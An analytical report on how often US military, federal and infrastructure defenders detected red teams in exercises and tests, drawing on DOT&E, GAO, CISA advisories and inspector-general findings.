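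The statement also covered more than exercises, because DOT&E based its summary for that year on tests of weapon and information systems as well as assessments of commands and services. In 2017 and 2018, DOT&E had drawn its findings on improvement from exercises, so the wider set of events could explain some of the difference.

The growing number of defenders taking part is a stronger reason to be cautious about the improvement than the apparent contradiction. Regional centres joined half of the exercises in fiscal 2014, and DOT&E saw their participation grow again in fiscal 2015, along with that of Cyber Protection Teams. If an exercise in 2014 tested only local staff, and one in 2016 also tested a regional centre and a protection team, the second group would probably detect more even if no individual defender had improved. The later results would be a better measure of the department's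 real defences, but some of the rise would come from the change in the test.

Another reason is that commands are assessed repeatedly and get help making repairs in between. DOT&E wrote in its chapter on fiscal 2023 that commands almost always do better the next time. Pacific Command appears in DOT&E's lists year after year. The improvement there may be real, but experts have tested and helped that headquarters many times, so its results are poor evidence about a network that no red team has visited.

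Detection probably improved between fiscal 2014 and 2017, at least at the headquarters that took part in exercises. Two findings support this, although they share most of their data. The IDA study accounted for some changes in how red teams attacked. DOT&E called the starting rate low, and the size of the improvement is unknown. Fast detection with an effective response was still rare in 2019.

### Fiscal 2020 and 2021

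By fiscal 2019, Cyber Command and the services had begun pooling large volumes of network logs, which let hunt teams search for signs of an intruder across separate networks and over much longer periods. These searches might have uncovered red teams that defenders had initially missed. DOT&E planned to assess the new capability in fiscal 2020.

The COVID-19 pandemic then reduced the programme to 33 activities: 27 assessments and six persistent operations, which continued remotely. DOT&E said its assessors examined the timeliness of detection and response that year, but it published no result for it. It reported that commands which regularly trained under cyberattack could better sustain their critical missions, with fewer losses. A command can achieve that by detecting attacks earlier, switching to backup methods or restoring its systems faster, so the finding does not show that detection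 had improved.

A year later, DOT&E described an analysis of exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2020. DOT&E distinguished between the phases of an attack and did not give an overall trend in detection. Defenders had particular difficulty detecting intruders as they moved through a network in search of a target.

Moving inside a network can involve many actions. If defenders still find this phase hard to detect, those actions probably don't give them many independent chances to catch the red team, and the same blind spot may hide most of the actions.

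DOT&E also reported in fiscal 2021 that red teams had difficulty degrading critical missions where well-trained staff actively defended a network and used elements of "zero trust", which means checking each request for data, even from users and devices already inside the network. DOT&E did not say how much of this protection came from earlier detection.

### Fiscal 2022 and 2023

The clearest failures by red teams came in fiscal 2022. DOT&E reported that staff at some combatant commands had secured their headquarters networks so well that, in at least two commands, red teams could not break in, or move around when given access. Assessors can give a red team access to skip the first break-in and test what an intruder could do next. Getting stuck at this point indicates a strong defence, but it does not show whether anyone detected the red team.

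Such results were not typical of the department. DOT&E wrote in the same chapter that its red teams routinely breached network perimeters. It judged that defences against low- and mid-skilled opponents had improved over the previous decade, and that better network visibility had contributed to the defenders' successes. It had only limited data on whether commands could keep their missions going against an advanced opponent.

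In fiscal 2023, DOT&E assessed nine combatant commands and four services. Several of the commands had improved their network perimeter defences and their ability to detect and respond to threats rapidly since earlier years. DOT&E reported that, as a result, defenders stopped red teams from reaching their objectives in more events than before.

This finding is more informative than the earlier claims because it connects better defence with what happened to the red team. But DOT&E credited perimeter defence and faster detection without separating their effects, and it didn't publish how many events there were or in how many of them defenders stopped the red team. Its wording could mean an increase from two events to four or from two to ten.

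Red teams may also have become harder to detect at some commands. Several commands, led by Indo-Pacific Command (formerly Pacific Command), were making their exercises more realistic, and DOT&E's red teams played more advanced adversaries in selected events. If the commands that improved also faced these stronger teams, the real progress would be greater than the results suggest. DOT&E did not name the commands, so this can't be checked.

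Red teams that got past the perimeter were still generally successful in fiscal 2023, and defences against them were often lacking. Local defenders varied within a single exercise, and those with more resources and better training tended to be more capable. DOT&E saw particular room for improvement at the services' component headquarters, which support the combatant commands. A red team that cannot enter the main headquarters may therefore find an easier way in through a component headquarters.

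DOT&E has since published its *FY 2024 Annual Report* and a report for fiscal 2025, so the fiscal 2023 findings may not describe today's defences.

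## Detection in tests of weapon systems

The fullest public source on detection in weapon system tests, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), describes particular tests in which defenders missed the red team, but it gives no detection rate or trend over time. DOT&E's summaries of combatant command exercises, by contrast, describe trends but few individual incidents.

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine the Defense Department's weapon cybersecurity. GAO read reports on cybersecurity tests of selected weapon systems from 2012 to 2017. It chose at least one programme from each armed service and included several kinds of system, such as aircraft, ships and communication systems. All were major programmes, a category that generally started at $480 million for research and development or $2.79 billion for procurement.

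GAO also interviewed officials from nine programme offices, the military test agencies and the National Security Agency. It chose the nine offices to cover every service and to include systems with many connections to other weapons, so their officials' opinions can't be generalised to all programmes. The detection findings come from the test reports, not from these interviews.

### Vulnerability and detection in GAO's findings

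GAO found that nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational tests in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to threaten a mission. In its overview, it added that testers could take control of these systems with fairly simple tools and "largely operate undetected". In its detailed findings, GAO reported that testers went completely undetected in "some assessments" but did not give a number, so the report does not establish that defenders missed the red team in nearly every system, as the overview might suggest.

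For several of the best-known tests, GAO describes the systems' vulnerabilities but does not say whether anyone noticed the testers. In one test, two people got into a weapon system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. In another, testers guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third team found that the programme had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and used the same weaknesses to take control again.

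Such examples still indicate how quickly defenders would have to work. If a red team gains full control in a day, defenders who detect the intrusion after two days are too late to prevent the takeover. One test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary can spend months or years on an attack. Password-breaking time is more useful for showing how little time defenders may have once an attack begins.

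### Where detection failed

Defenders must complete four steps to stop an intruder. A sensor, log or visible effect must register the activity (sensing). A person must see that evidence (noticing) and conclude that an attack is under way (interpreting). Someone must then respond effectively (acting). The table applies these steps to GAO's cases.

| What happened in the test | Step that failed |
|---|---|
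| Testers worked for several weeks without detection | Sensing, noticing or interpreting; GAO does not say which |
| Testers made no effort to hide, and nobody discovered them | Sensing, noticing or interpreting; GAO does not say which |
| Intrusion detection software flagged the testers, but users did not know | Noticing |
| Logs recorded the testers, but operators did not review them | Noticing |
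| An alarm identified the testers, but it was always red | Interpreting |
| Testers rebooted the system, and operators assumed an ordinary crash | Interpreting |
| Operators tried to block the testers, who easily got around the block | Acting |
| Testers took over operators' terminals | Not reported |
| Testers put a false message on users' screens | Not reported |
| Testers downloaded 100 gigabytes of data | Not reported |

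The team that went unnoticed for weeks may not have been the deliberately "noisy" one. GAO describes them in consecutive sentences but does not connect them, so its report is not evidence that a noisy team went unnoticed for weeks.

The testers' stay of several weeks was near the upper end for a weapon test, since defence officials told GAO that most tests last between a few days and a few weeks. According to GAO, defenders never detected the team, so the time to detect is known only to be longer than the stay.

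Failure to detect a team that was not trying to hide is stronger evidence of poor defence than failure to detect a careful one, because the intruders' skill at hiding cannot explain why defenders missed them. The system may have had no working sensors, or it may have had sensors whose output nobody used. GAO does not say how long the noisy team's test lasted.

#### Evidence that nobody saw

In several tests, users never saw the available evidence of the red team's activity. Intrusion detection software correctly marked the testers' activity as suspicious, but users were unaware of the alerts. According to multiple test reports, operators also had not reviewed logs that contained the red team's activity. One system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs.

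These tests count as misses because the users did not recognise an intrusion, despite the alerts and log entries. GAO refers to "users" and "operators" and does not say whether the alerts also went to a regional centre that might have acted on them.

Better sensors would do little for such a system. The chance that defenders complete all four steps is a product:

P(success) = P(sense) × P(notice) × P(interpret) × P(act)

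Each factor after the first is the chance of completing that step once the previous one has succeeded. If the four chances were 90%, 50%, 50% and 70% (invented numbers), defenders would succeed against about 16% of attacks. Perfect sensors would raise this to 17.5%. Raising the chance that someone sees the evidence from 50% to 90% would instead raise it to about 28%.

#### Evidence that operators misread

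One intrusion alarm correctly identified the red team but did not make the operators more aware of the intrusion, because it always showed red. Warnings were so common that the operators had stopped responding to them.

It would be unfair to blame the operators alone, because an alarm that is always on carries no information. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack | red) = P(red | attack) × P(attack) / P(red)

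If the alarm is red all the time, both P(red | attack) and P(red) equal 1, and the chance of an attack given a red alarm is the same as the chance of an attack at any other moment. Now suppose that attacks take place in 1% of hours, and that a better alarm turns red in all of those hours and in 5% of the others. A red alarm would then mean a 17% chance of an attack:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 17%

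Five out of six alarms would still be false, but an operator would have good reason to investigate each one. In GAO's case, the failure appeared when operators had to interpret the alarm, but it was caused by how the department had built or configured the alarm.

A test team imitated a denial-of-service attack, which prevents people from using a system, by rebooting the weapon system so that it briefly could not carry out its mission. The operators noticed the reboot but told the testers that they had not suspected an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Operators of an unreliable system can therefore fail to recognize an attack even when they notice its effects.

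Secrecy may make misreadings more likely. Defence officials told GAO that some operators and defenders lack the security clearance to see information about threats to their systems or the systems' vulnerabilities. They would have to recognise an attack without knowing which weaknesses an attacker was likely to use. GAO does not link this problem to the crash or to any other test.

#### Detection without containment

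In one test, operators detected the red team's attempts to break in but failed to contain it, because it easily got around the steps they took to block it. In another test, operators needed outside help to restore the system after the red team compromised it.

When operators failed to detect an attack, the test team told them about it so that the team could still assess their response. An operator who then dealt with the attack would have contained an intrusion without detecting it, so the usual formula for the share of intrusions contained doesn't work for such tests. Analysts would need to separate the operators who found the red team from those the testers had alerted, but GAO does not separate them when it says that some operators could not respond effectively even after they had identified an attack or learned of it from the testers.

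#### Three cases with no detection result

GAO does not say whether defenders detected the red team in any of the report's most vivid examples, which are in the section on protection.

In one test, the testers took over the operators' terminals. They could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. They disrupted it and watched how the operators responded. The operators evidently reacted, but they may have mistaken the attack for a fault.

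Another team made a message appear on users' terminals that told them to insert two quarters to continue. Users almost certainly noticed the message, but GAO does not say whether they recognized it as a sign of an intrusion or reported it.

The team that downloaded 100 gigabytes may have left much less visible evidence. A large transfer can stand out in network records if someone monitors outgoing traffic, but GAO does not describe any monitoring or the route the data took. It also does not give the transfer speed, so the copying could have taken minutes or days. The case shows that the system's controls allowed a large download, but not whether anyone noticed it.

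### How far the cases apply

GAO warned that each example is unique to one weapon system and does not apply to all of them. The systems were still under development, and their programmes could fix weaknesses before troops received the systems. GAO also left out details to keep the systems anonymous, and the department reviewed the report for secrets before its release. Readers therefore cannot check whether several examples came from the same test, or whether the tests with poor detection were typical of those GAO read about.

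The test reports are also old, dating from 2012 to 2017. GAO noted that, because weapons take so long to develop, the results mostly reflect policies in force before the department began to take weapon cybersecurity more seriously, around 2014. Testers told GAO that programme offices had previously tried to avoid cyber assessments, arguing that their systems had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. Later tests may have produced better results, particularly where the fix was simple, such as assigning someone to read the logs.

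The examples also do not make clear which defenders took part. Several tests limited or simulated the weapon's connections to outside systems, and one took place in a laboratory. A regional centre that normally watches a weapon's network traffic might have had little or nothing to watch in such a test. If so, a result of "undetected" means only that the operators and their equipment did not detect the red team, and the full defence the weapon would have in service was not tested.

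The department sent GAO technical comments but did not publish a rebuttal. GAO incorporated the comments where it thought appropriate and made no recommendations.

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment, and they pointed to the security controls they had installed. Others questioned the tests' realism because testers had received more access and information about a system than a real adversary would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed this objection, saying that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that the extra information helps a test team imitate a more capable opponent.

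The objection is stronger against the findings on vulnerability than against those on detection. Inside information could certainly help a red team get in faster, and might help it avoid sensors. But it does not explain why nobody discovered a team that was deliberately making its activity conspicuous, or why operators left logs unread. The testers also generally used beginner to moderate techniques, which should have made them easier to find than an advanced opponent.

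The short tests may have made detection either easier or harder. Outside factors cut one red team's assessment of a system to only 41 hours. In a longer test, defenders might have found the team, but the team could also have worked more slowly and attracted less attention.

### Evidence since 2018

The department has tested far more systems since the start of GAO's period. DOT&E counted 21 cybersecurity tests of acquisition programmes in fiscal 2014 and nearly 70 in fiscal 2018. These totals do not show how often defenders detected a red team.

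Much of the later public reporting doesn't measure detection. DOT&E, for example, wrote that most operational tests had found significant vulnerabilities and limits on a system's ability to continue a mission or recover quickly after an attack. Neither finding shows whether defenders noticed the attacks. DOT&E did report improved detection on command networks, but it observed this in exercises, so the result can't be applied to weapon tests.

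GAO returned to weapon cybersecurity in March 2021 and looked at contracts. Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* reports that contracts in the programmes GAO reviewed had unclear cybersecurity requirements or none. Contracts could affect detection indirectly. For instance, a contractor that is not required to provide useful logs may deliver a system that leaves defenders little to examine. But GAO's finding does not show how defenders performed.

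GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) tracks whether programmes held their cybersecurity assessments on time. Fewer major programmes completed them before key events than in the previous year. Among programmes on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route meant to take no more than five years, only four of 19 (21%) had completed or planned the recommended assessments before moving to another pathway, compared with three of 12 (25%) the previous year. Several programmes planned to test later than the guidance recommended. A late test can still reveal that operators ignore an alarm, but by then the alarm may be harder to redesign.

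According to the same assessment, officials working on the Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile told GAO that tests so far had not required any design changes or software updates. This is reassuring about the security of the missile's design, but it doesn't show whether its operators would recognise an intruder.

DOT&E judged six of 12 systems (50%) survivable in fiscal 2025, compared with 40 of 132 (30%) in the previous nine fiscal years. It judged the other six wholly or partly not survivable, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyberattack. With only 12 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the 2025 rate runs from about 21% to 79%, so chance could easily account for the rise. The measure also covers threats other than cyberattack, and a system could survive because the red team never got in or because the system kept working during an attack that nobody noticed.

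Reports on individual programmes could fill the gap if they included detection times and described the defenders' role in each test. DOT&E reported that the office responsible for MHS GENESIS, the military's electronic health record system, continues to pay for persistent cyber operations against it. These operations could reveal delays in detection that a one-week test would miss. In its fiscal 2025 entry on the system, DOT&E recommends continuing them but gives no detection result.

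Some results are not public. In December 2024, DOT&E issued a classified report on a cyber test of the secret-level version of DoD365, the Defense Department's cloud office software. When the Joint Interoperability Test Command assessed another version in August 2025, DOT&E had too few staff to observe and planned to read the command's report later.

That assessment took place three months after the defence secretary had ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. DOT&E did not say whether the cuts caused it to miss the DoD365 assessment. With fewer observers, it will depend more on the test agencies' accounts of what defenders noticed.

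## Detection in tests of civilian agencies and infrastructure operators

Few civilian tests are published, but those that are include details that the military summaries omit, such as the number of red-team actions and, in some cases, the date someone noticed the red team. CISA publishes some of its results as advisories. Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside federal departments, also attack their own departments' systems to test whether security staff react.

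CISA's teams judge detection partly through "deconfliction" requests, in which defenders ask the trusted agents whether suspicious activity belongs to the red team. If nobody asks, CISA takes that as a sign that the team is still undetected.

### Five months inside a federal agency

In a SILENTSHIELD test, CISA's red team attacks a federal agency without warning its defenders and stays in its network for months, as a foreign intelligence service might. One purpose is to measure how long an intruder could remain there. Advisory AA24-193A, released on 11 July 2024, describes a SILENTSHIELD test of a large civilian agency (CISA, 2024). The test ran for about eight months in 2023, and the red team spent the last three working openly with the defenders.

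The team first got in through a web server in a group of Solaris machines. The server ran Oracle business software with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly told the trusted agents about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly. CISA judged that a proper investigation would have found traces of the intrusion and should have led to a full incident response.

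The delay also left time for a real attack. About two weeks after the red team got in, code for exploiting the flaw became public, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw. CISA does not make clear whether that happened at the same agency.

On the first server, the team found an old backup file with a scrambled password for a privileged account. The password was weak, so the team quickly recovered it and used the account to reach much of the Solaris network. It then captured the password of an account that the agency's vulnerability scanner used, which gave it control of every Solaris machine. The team kept this access for months but had no credentials that worked on the agency's Windows network.

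The team entered the Windows network separately, by phishing. It chose employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one of them opened a malicious file. The team searched shared folders from that person's workstation and found a list of passwords left by a former employee. Two of the accounts had powerful privileges, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The team eventually took over a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network, and copied every user's credentials.

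The agency's network also had trusted connections to other federal organisations. The red team obtained a working password at one partner, used it to find a weakly protected administrator account at a second partner, and broke into a machine there. In describing this step, CISA does not mention any reaction from either partner's defenders.

The agency had many chances to notice the red team. A bug in one of the team's programs sent 8 GB of traffic through the network in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. After meeting its first objectives, the team used a wider range of tools, often less sophisticated ones, to attract the defenders' attention. It left the system logs in place so that the defenders could trace its actions.

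After five months, the red team told the agency's security operations centre, which monitors the network, about the test. The centre had not asked for deconfliction and did not appear to be investigating. Because CISA told the centre before it had detected the team, the centre's time to detect is known only to be longer than five months. The minimum is shorter for the Windows network because the phishing came later, but CISA does not say when the phishing took place.

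### What the agency's staff did notice

CISA concluded overall that network defenders did not detect the red team during the first phase. That was true of the security operations centre, but other staff and some of the tested agency's software detected parts of the intrusion.

The agency's endpoint detection software, which monitors individual computers for signs of attack, quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the file delivered by the phishing email. The defenders did not always read the software's alerts as part of their daily routine, so these cases are closer to automatic blocking than to detection by the defenders.

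The Solaris administrators noticed odd network behaviour and investigated it for weeks, searching for files, recording outgoing traffic and probing the server that relayed the red team's commands. The red team watched them do this, then reinstalled its software in a new location and switched to another relay. The security operations centre did not know about the investigation.

The agency's forensics team also wrote a report on the original break-in to the Solaris servers. The report covered only the vulnerable servers and left out the administrators' inquiry. CISA thought the team should have treated that inquiry as evidence that the intruder had spread.

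The forensics report probably counts as a detection, but it may not count as the defenders' own discovery, because the red team had already told the agency's trusted agents about the unpatched server. CISA does not date the report or the administrators' investigation, so neither can be used to measure time to detection. It is fairest to say that staff found parts of the intrusion but nobody recognised how far it went.

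The Solaris investigation also shows that counting deconfliction requests can understate detection. Several people examined the red team's activity for weeks without making a request, so a test that counted only requests would have recorded that nobody noticed it.

CISA learned that the agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams, which relied on particular techniques. A new attacker using different methods avoided nearly all of their detections. Any detection rate from the agency's internal tests would probably have been higher than its rate against an unfamiliar intruder.

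### Missing logs and the joint phase

The agency kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days. If that limit applied to the first servers the team entered, the records of the first two or three months of the intrusion were gone by the time CISA told the security centre about it. The endpoint software kept quarantined files for 30 days.

The agency had never collected some other records and could not easily use others. On the Solaris machines, the standard command log recorded a program's name but not its location, so a malicious program with the same name as a legitimate one looked identical. The defenders did not monitor the network's outgoing domain-name lookups, which an intruder can use to send hidden messages, because they believed their parent organisation was doing so. Hardware failures and limited network capacity caused further gaps. In other cases the agency had moved important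 data to long-term storage without analysing it.

Some of the surviving evidence was misleading because the red team had changed the dates on its files. The agency's analysts trusted those dates and misjudged when the breach had happened. A real victim that made the same mistake could report detecting a breach much faster than it actually did.

During the three-month joint phase, CISA met the agency's senior technical staff every week. It withheld the names of compromised machines and malicious files so that the staff had to develop their own ways of finding them. The staff combined endpoint alerts, email records, copies of computer memory and lists of misused administrator accounts. According to CISA, the agency understood the full extent of the intrusion only after it analysed logs from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins together.

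CISA reported that the tested agency responded measurably faster to known techniques and that new detection rules revealed methods its staff had not seen before. After the agency's security centre made endpoint alerts part of its daily work, it spotted new attempts to move between machines. The agency also removed more than 30% of its Windows service accounts, which are for programs rather than people, and rebuilt clusters of servers from scratch.

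CISA did not publish the response times. The staff also knew by then that a red team was in their network, so the improvement shows how well they could hunt for an intruder they had been told about. Only another unannounced test would show whether they could discover one on their own.

### Two tests of infrastructure operators

CISA tests infrastructure operators, which are not federal agencies, only at their request and has published results with their cooperation. These operators may therefore care more about security than those that never ask for a test.

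In each of these tests, the red team first tries to stay hidden while it works towards the operator's most sensitive systems. It then carries out a fixed set of conspicuous actions to see whether anyone responds. The results of this second phase are the closest thing in the recent public evidence to a detection rate for single actions.

#### The 2022 test

CISA (2023) described a three-month test in 2022 of a large infrastructure operator with sites across the United States (advisory AA23-059A). The red team got in by phishing, took over a domain controller and moved among several sites. It did not reach either of its two target systems, because a multifactor authentication prompt blocked it at one and it ran out of time at the other.

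CISA wrote that the operator had a mature approach to security but did not detect the red team at any point, even when the team was trying to provoke a response. However, three of the 13 conspicuous actions that CISA listed drew a reaction. Something or someone stopped the red team's collection of data on users and computers in the Windows network, and the operator isolated the machine and sent it for forensic examination. Antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file. Four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack to the defensive staff.

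CISA does not report that anyone followed up on the antivirus removal. That leaves two of the 13 actions (15%) that people noticed, or three (23%) if any reaction counts. The other ten drew no reaction, including the transfer of 1 GB of mock sensitive data to an outside computer.

#### The test published in 2024

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, advisory AA24-326A of November 2024, covers a test of about three months in which the defenders did much better, although they had help at the start. The red team's phishing failed because security software blocked its malicious files. The software also raised an alert, but nobody read it. The team then found a web shell, a hidden program for running commands on a web server, that an outsider had left during an earlier security check. The team used it to get in and immediately told the trusted agents.

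CISA then sent the operator an official notice of the vulnerability, and the defenders started hunting for an intruder only after that. They took the affected website off the public internet but left the server running. They formally declared an incident a week later, after working out that someone had used the web shell to enter the internal network. A week was a long time in this test because the red team needed only about two weeks from its first access to take over a domain controller.

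Over the next several weeks the defenders removed much of the team's access, until it had software on only four machines. In records of network traffic, they noticed that someone was using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusual periods. This led them to a management server through which the team could reach several sensitive systems. The trusted agents confirmed that this was the red team's activity a week after the team had given them proof that it controlled sensitive systems.

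Nearly all these successes were on Linux machines. The defenders largely missed the team's activity on the Windows network, and for several months they also missed it on old machines that had no endpoint software. CISA said that its teams often gain access to Active Directory, the system that manages accounts on a Windows network, and rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. CISA gave no numbers, but the remark suggests that this weakness is also common in its unpublished tests.

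The red team and the trusted agents eventually decided that the defenders should stop blocking the red team and only report what they saw. The test therefore cannot show whether the defenders would have removed the red team's remaining access.

#### The conspicuous actions compared

CISA used nearly the same conspicuous actions in both tests. It counts 13 in the 2024 advisory but lists only 12 entries, apparently because it combined two kinds of movement between machines that the earlier advisory listed separately. The table keeps them separate.

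| Red team's action | Reaction in the 2022 test | Reaction in the test published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned internal machines for open ports | None | None reported |
| Listed all Windows users and computers | Collection stopped; operator isolated the machine | Operator identified the tool and blocked one of the team's domains |
| Sent out 1 GB of mock sensitive data | None | First attempt probably blocked; second succeeded; operator cut off the machine hours later |
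| Connected a workstation to an outside computer | None | Operator blocked the traffic but apparently did not trace the workstation |
| Locked administrators out of their accounts | None | Accounts reopened within minutes, probably automatically |
| Created a local administrator on a workstation | None | Automatic removal of administrator rights |
| Created a local administrator on a server | None | Automatic removal of administrator rights |
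| Created an administrator for the whole Windows network | None | None at first, because the alert was switched off |
| Moved between workstations | None | None |
| Moved from a workstation to a domain controller | None | None |
| Connected a domain controller to an outside computer | None | None |
| Ran well-known malware on a domain controller | Antivirus removed the file | Endpoint software removed the file |
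| Simulated ransomware | Four users reported it | Two of nine users reported it; staff found every affected machine |

In the test published in 2024, people appear to have responded to four of the 13 actions (31%), software alone dealt with another four, and five drew no response. The count of human responses is uncertain because the block on the workstation's traffic may have been automatic, and CISA said its team could not see everything the operator did.

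When the conspicuous actions began, the defenders in the later test had already spent weeks chasing the red team, while those in the 2022 test had no confirmed sign of an intruder. The difference between 15% and 31% therefore does not show a difference in skill.

The 1 GB transfer in the later test shows that an operator can detect a red team and remove its access but still lose data. A proxy, a server that relays traffic to the internet, probably blocked the first attempt. The red team then split the data into 100 MB blocks and got all of it out. The operator noticed the team's access to that machine and removed it, but only hours later.

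### Inspectors general and simulated data theft

Two inspectors general have tested directly whether security staff would notice someone stealing records. Both used made-up personal data and started from computers inside the department, so the tests did not measure whether defenders would notice an initial break-in.

#### The Commerce Department

Between 16 and 21 March 2022, Commerce Department inspectors carried out more than 70 malicious activities on the network of the Office of the Secretary, the department's central management office. They ran malware, installed unauthorised software, changed security settings and sent data out of the network. Commerce Department OIG's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS' Cybersecurity Incident Response Program Increase the Risk* (2023) reports that the office's security centre missed over 98% of these activities.

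The only known detection came from a separate centre that serves the whole department. Its staff happened to notice a test while updating their monitoring software and alerted the local centre on 23 March, seven days after the tests began. The local centre may have detected nothing by itself. The inspectors thought their work would probably have gone entirely unnoticed without this coincidence.

The department detected one of the 70 actions, or 1.4%, but still discovered the campaign. At that rate, defenders would have a 63% chance of noticing at least one of 70 independent actions, but a 13% chance if the intruder needed only ten. The inspectors described their attacks as simple enough for a low-skilled attacker, so a careful intruder would probably have been harder to notice.

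The inspectors also stole data in more than 30 transfers that nobody detected. Ten of these contained 100,000 records each, the number at which CISA considers a loss a major incident. Software blocked one other transfer and raised an alert, but the network team that received the alert took no action and did not pass it to either security centre.

After the department-wide centre raised the alarm, the local centre destroyed some of the evidence by scanning the affected laptops for malware before copying their contents. It then struggled to decrypt the laptops, which delayed the investigation by up to two weeks. The Commerce Department OIG counted 24 times when the department-wide centre had to ask for a reply or an update.

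#### The Interior Department

The Interior Department's inspectors tested a cloud system that held sensitive personal information about tens of thousands of federal employees. They worked on a copy with the same data and security controls, so the test could not disrupt the real system. The department was allowed to cut off the inspectors' computer at any time, which would have ended the test.

Interior Department OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024) found that the department neither blocked nor detected any of more than 100 tests of exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a network. Inspectors carried out the tests over one week, using well-known techniques, an account without special privileges, and no added tools. They also watched the department's security logs and incident records as they worked, so they did not have to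 rely on the defenders' own reports.

In the last test, the inspectors tried to get caught by dropping the methods attackers use to avoid attention and sending out a gigabyte of data, but again there was no response. In total, they sent out more than 30 million fake records. Much of that total probably left during this final test, because they normally used sets of 10,000 records or fewer.

All 100 trials tested the same data-protection software on the same system, with no detections. This is strong evidence that the software did not work, but only weak evidence about the rest of the department. If the trials had been independent, the result would put the true detection rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, but they were not independent because they shared the same software and system.

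When the inspectors imitated an infected computer trying to contact known malware sites, either the department or CISA blocked all of the dozens of attempts. However, the defences did not detect sensitive data being sent to unlisted sites.

According to Nextgov's *Interior’s Cyber Threat Detection and Defenses are Sufficient, OIG Finds* (2022), Interior detected the inspector general's attacks on its public-facing systems in an earlier test and responded properly, an improvement on tests in 2015 and 2018. The two results are compatible because defenders who notice an attack on a public website may still overlook an ordinary account sending records out of the network.

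Agencies sometimes object to tests in which the red team starts with inside access. In The Record's *Census Bureau disputes inspector general claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access*, a bureau spokesperson said that an inspector general's red team had failed to get in on its own and that the bureau had then given it special access. As with the weapon tests, this objection is more about how easy the bureau is to penetrate than about whether its defenders notice an intruder.

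### Results by test

The two operators in this table are infrastructure organisations, and the other rows cover federal agencies. "Conspicuous actions" are those the red team meant defenders to notice.

| Test | Duration | What defenders noticed | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILENTSHIELD, 2023 (AA24-193A) | About 8 months, the last 3 joint | Parts of the Solaris intrusion; software quarantined some tools | Undated; the security centre learned of the test from CISA after 5 months | Local investigations that did not remove the team, then joint hunting and repairs |
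| Infrastructure operator, 2022 (AA23-059A) | 3 months | No known detection in the hidden phase; 2 of 13 conspicuous actions, plus one automatic removal | During the conspicuous phase | Isolated one machine; users reported the ransomware |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 (AA24-326A) | About 3 months | The web shell break-in and much of the Linux activity; about 4 of 13 conspicuous actions | After CISA's notice; incident declared a week after the first fix | Reduced the team to four machines, then stood down by agreement |
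| Commerce Department, 2022 | 6 days, with a follow-up in April | One of more than 70 activities, by chance | Alert 7 days after the start | Slow investigation that destroyed some evidence |
| Interior Department public systems, reported 2022 | — | The simulated attacks | — | Responded as agreed with the inspector general |
| Interior Department cloud system, reported 2024 | 1 week | None of more than 100 exfiltration tests | Never | Nothing |

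## Why intrusions were missed, and whether detected ones were contained

The best public evidence on which failures were common is in the annual chapters, where DOT&E reported weaknesses at every stage of defence, from detecting an intruder to acting in time. Individual cases, such as a weapon alarm that was always red or an administrator alert that someone had switched off, each show only how one defence failed.

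### Tools that looked for malware

According to DOT&E, defenders in fiscal 2015 relied mainly on signature-based detection tools, which raise an alert when they find a known pattern, such as a sequence of bytes from a malicious file. This works against malware that someone has already analysed. But most of the access that red teams gained that year involved native tools, which match no malware signature even when an attacker runs them.

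Stolen passwords cause a similar problem, because the computer accepts them and records an ordinary login. In its chapter on fiscal 2016, DOT&E wrote that defenders had no sensors that could detect an intruder using software or credentials approved for the network. They had to notice unusual behaviour instead, such as an account logging in at 3 a.m. to a machine its owner had never used. Few of the department's defenders had the tools to do this.

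In a comparison from fiscal 2017, DOT&E found that defenders detected red teams inside a network at much higher rates when the red teams had to use unauthorised tools than when they could use tools already on the network. This is the strongest evidence that native tools helped red teams hide, although DOT&E did not publish either rate.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of the tools. Red teams preferred native software, so they presumably brought their own tools only when they couldn't use it, for example because administrative programs were tightly controlled. Networks with such controls may also have had better defenders, who would have caught more intruders whatever tools they used. Still, the red teams' choices support the explanation. In exercises from fiscal 2014 to 2017, they preferred stolen credentials to software flaws, and DOT&E wrote that red teams favor credential theft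 because it is less likely to be detected.

Defenders can improve detection by restricting native tools and limiting what each account can do, as well as by adding sensors. These restrictions force an intruder to use methods that are easier to notice. DOT&E recommended both restrictions in fiscal 2017.

It also recommended whitelisting, which allows only approved programs to run, but whitelisting's effect on detection is less certain. Whitelisting blocks the foreign tools that defenders detect most easily but not the native ones, which are already approved. A network that adopted whitelisting alone might have fewer successful intrusions but detect a smaller share of them.

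The Host-Based Security System, the department's standard software for monitoring individual computers, also had problems. DOT&E reported in October 2012 that the software had shortfalls in supplying inventory data. With an incomplete inventory, defenders may not know which machines they are failing to monitor. In April 2014, DOT&E reported that an attacker could exploit the software itself. It found further shortfalls in fiscal 2015, which DISA acknowledged and addressed.

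Networks that US forces share with allies often had less protection. In fiscal 2019, DOT&E observed that most had no assigned regional provider and lacked the sensors a provider would need.

### How many accounts one defender can watch

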